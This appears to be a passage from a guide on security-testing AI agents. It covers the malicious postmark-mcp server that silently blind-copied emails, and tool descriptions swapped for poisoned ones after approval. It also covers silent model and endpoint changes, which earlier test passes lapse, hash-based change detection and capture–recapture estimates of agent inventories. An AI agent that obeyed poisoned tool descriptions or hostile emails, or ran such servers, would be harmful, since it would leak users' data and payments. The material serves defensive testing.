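The postmark-mcp package is a good example of how little may be visible. Someone published it on npm in 2025 as an MCP server for Postmark, a service that companies use to send email. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. The public vulnerability database entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days later.

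The number of victims is uncertain. Koi's estimate of about 300 organisations assumes that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, some of which may have been clean versions.

If the invoice agent had used this server, comparing tool listings would have shown no difference because, according to Koi, the extra line was the only change. But the version number and the package's hash would have differed. The agent's trace would have recorded the recipient the model chose but not the blind copy, which the server added afterwards. Testers can check for this by sending one message through the tool and comparing the recipients in the call with those in the mail provider's log.

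A tool's description can also change after someone has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a server that passes a security review and then replaces its harmless descriptions with poisoned ones. When the catalogue came out in March 2026, MCP clients didn't alert users to such changes. *ETDI* (2025) traces the problem to clients that approve a tool by its name or for a session and typically don't check the full definition again. The company can check for changes itself by saving each approved definition and comparing it with the current one.

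A model alias can begin to point to a new version without anyone at the company changing the agent, which leaves the old version in the inventory. Using a fixed version number makes unexpected changes less likely, but the provider may still change the software or hardware that runs the model.

### How often models and tools change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider. They collected data for more than four months and tracked each endpoint for 83 days on average. Every hour, they sent each endpoint a one-letter prompt and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They identified 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (15%), a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

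Chauvin and colleagues found that providers differed widely, with no changes at OpenAI and 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. They couldn't confirm the changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used a different method and found a higher rate. Within 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. One model name began pointing to an entirely different model.

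A detected change can come from a switch in hardware rather than a new model. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) detected a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. They also compared providers of the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable. A company with a provider like DeepInfra should retest on fixed dates, because retesting after each detected change would mean retesting after nearly every check.

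*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct figures on how tool definitions change. It compares the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. These shares cover each server's whole history, so they don't give a monthly rate.

Two studies of the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, cover known periods, but the registry doesn't record tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked at 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address, and 40.6% had changed at least once without any change of identifier. Rewritten descriptions account for most of the 40.6%, and many may only improve the wording. The 4.2% that moved their service to a different host are more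 worrying, because clients that already use the server get no notice. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found much less change: 11.9% of registry records and 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's figure covers up to eleven months and leaves out servers that never published a second version. Bharti also found that the busiest 5% of servers made 61% of all changes. Because the same servers keep changing, extrapolating from the daily rate would have put the share of records that change in 30 days at 35.8%, three times the actual share. An average rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much the servers used by one company's agent will change.

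A tool's behavior may also change while its version stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent test requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers and repeated them eleven times over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed even though the researchers had fixed the versions. Three of the seven changed after the same version was reinstalled. Reinstalling a server can bring in newer versions of the packages it depends on, which may explain those three changes.

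Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to a set of requests when a company approves the tool, then repeating a secret selection of those requests later. This could reveal a change on a server that another firm runs, where the company can't inspect the code, but not a change that leaves the responses the same, as the blind copy in postmark-mcp probably did.

### Which test results lapse

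A pass applies only to the model, tools and settings that the testers attacked. Leshin and colleagues warn that earlier safety validation may no longer hold after a silent model change. Few changes invalidate every earlier pass, though. If the agent ignored a hostile email in 30 runs, a new model completely invalidates that pass. But it doesn't affect a test in which the testers sent a £501 payment request straight to the accounts server and the server required approval, because no model took part.

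A finding from a failed test, however, should stay open until the agent passes a retest with varied attacks. A new model may resist the email that worked on the old one but still be vulnerable to a different wording.

| Change | What lapses | What still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version or system prompt | Every pass that relied on the model ignoring hostile text | Direct tests of servers, credentials and the contract index | The top-ranked paths, 30 runs each |
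| Tool description or input format | Passes that relied on the model, on any path, because the model receives all the descriptions together | Direct tests, if the server's code is the same | A check of the new text for hidden instructions, then the top-ranked paths |
| Server version, hash or address | Direct tests of that server, and passes on paths through it | Direct tests of other servers | Its limits and approvals, and the comparison of calls with the provider's log |
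| New tool or server | The claim that the plan covers the main paths, and passes that relied on the model | Direct tests of the existing components | Tests of the new component, its paths, and the old top-ranked paths |
| Wider credential or weaker approval rule | Any decision to skip paths because of the old limit | Passes in which the model never attempted the action | The skipped paths |
| More people can write to a data store | The ranking of paths that start there | Direct tests of other components | Those paths, with text planted by the new route |

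Retests should begin with the runs that contain no hostile email. Liu and colleagues had language models revise MCP servers the way developers do, and GPT-5.4's performance on ordinary tasks fell by 13.7% with the revised servers. If a changed input format stops the invoice agent from calling `read_supplier`, the agent will leak no bank details and could look safe even though it is broken.

The company can detect many of these changes by hashing every tool definition, package, prompt and permission record each day and comparing each hash with the approved value. Bharti similarly recommends rechecking a registry description as soon as its hash changes, and the whole catalogue periodically. Checking only the servers with the most past changes works badly. In Bharti's data, rechecking the top 5% would have caught about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. An agent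 with three servers doesn't need such a ranking, because a script can check all of them every day.

Hashes don't cover a hosted model or the code of a server that another firm runs, so the company also needs a fixed schedule for retesting. Repeating the top-ranked paths every three months seems reasonable for the invoice agent, given that 15% of endpoints changed in about that time. An agent that moves larger sums should be retested more often. The testers should also repeat the comparison on the last day of the engagement, in case somebody changed the agent during testing.

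### Estimating what both searches missed

The observed list is also incomplete, and the testers can estimate how much is missing with capture–recapture, a method from biology. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. Software engineers have used the same reasoning since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after two people separately inspect a document or program. If both people found mostly the same defects, few probably remain.

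With n₁ items from the first search, n₂ from the second and m in both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose a company runs several agents. Its configuration files show 18 components and its logs show 15, with 12 in both. Together they show 18 + 15 − 12 = 21 components. The logs include 12 of the 18 components in the configuration files, or two-thirds. If the logs also include two-thirds of all the components, the total is 18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5, so one or two are probably missing from both sources. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a standard uncertainty calculation gives a range of about 21 to 25.

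The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every component is equally easy to find. Agent inventories will often break both assumptions. The estimate leaves out components that neither search could have found, such as tools that developers wrote directly into the host's code and that appear in neither the configuration files nor the logs. Whether the company had two such tools or twenty, the counts would still be 18, 15 and 12, and the estimate would still be 22.5. The estimate is also too low when the same well-known components turn up easily in both searches, because that raises m.

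The estimated total can also be too high. A gateway log shows only remote servers, so comparing it with a list of mostly local programs gives a small overlap and inflates the estimate. Recording one component under two names also inflates it. Changes to the agent's components between the two searches have a similar effect, so the company should do both searches in the same week.

A third source can help check whether the 21 components are the full set. Suppose the identity records list ten components, and only seven are among the 21. The first two sources together then include 70% of the components in the third, which suggests a total of about 30. The company should keep looking, starting with whatever the three new components have in common. If all ten had been among the 21, the testers could be somewhat more confident that the inventory was complete, except for tools that need no credential.

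### Whether a stale list is worse than none

*Agent SBOM and Supply Chain Assessment* calls an inventory that no longer matches the running agent "worse than no BOM" because it gives false confidence. If that were always true, a company that can't keep its inventory current would be better off without one.

An inaccurate inventory can be worse than none when people use it to rule something out without checking. Suppose the invoice company had used postmark-mcp and its inventory still listed version 1.0.15 on the day of the public warning. An employee might see a clean version listed and close the matter while the agent ran 1.0.16. Without an inventory, the employee would have had to check the machine. Testers who read that a person approves every outgoing email might skip six paths, whereas a blank entry would have made them ask.

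An outdated inventory is better than none when testers use it to decide where to start and then compare it with the running agent. Testers who began with the invoice company's outdated inventory would still have planned 12 of the 27 paths on the first day. They would also have noticed that the web server was missing from it. Without an inventory, they would have seen the web server as one more entry in a configuration file, with nothing to suggest that the company had never reviewed it.

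The company should therefore keep the old list, record on it the date someone last compared it with the running agent, and confirm any entry before using it to leave something out of the tests. Confirming a version number usually takes a few minutes.
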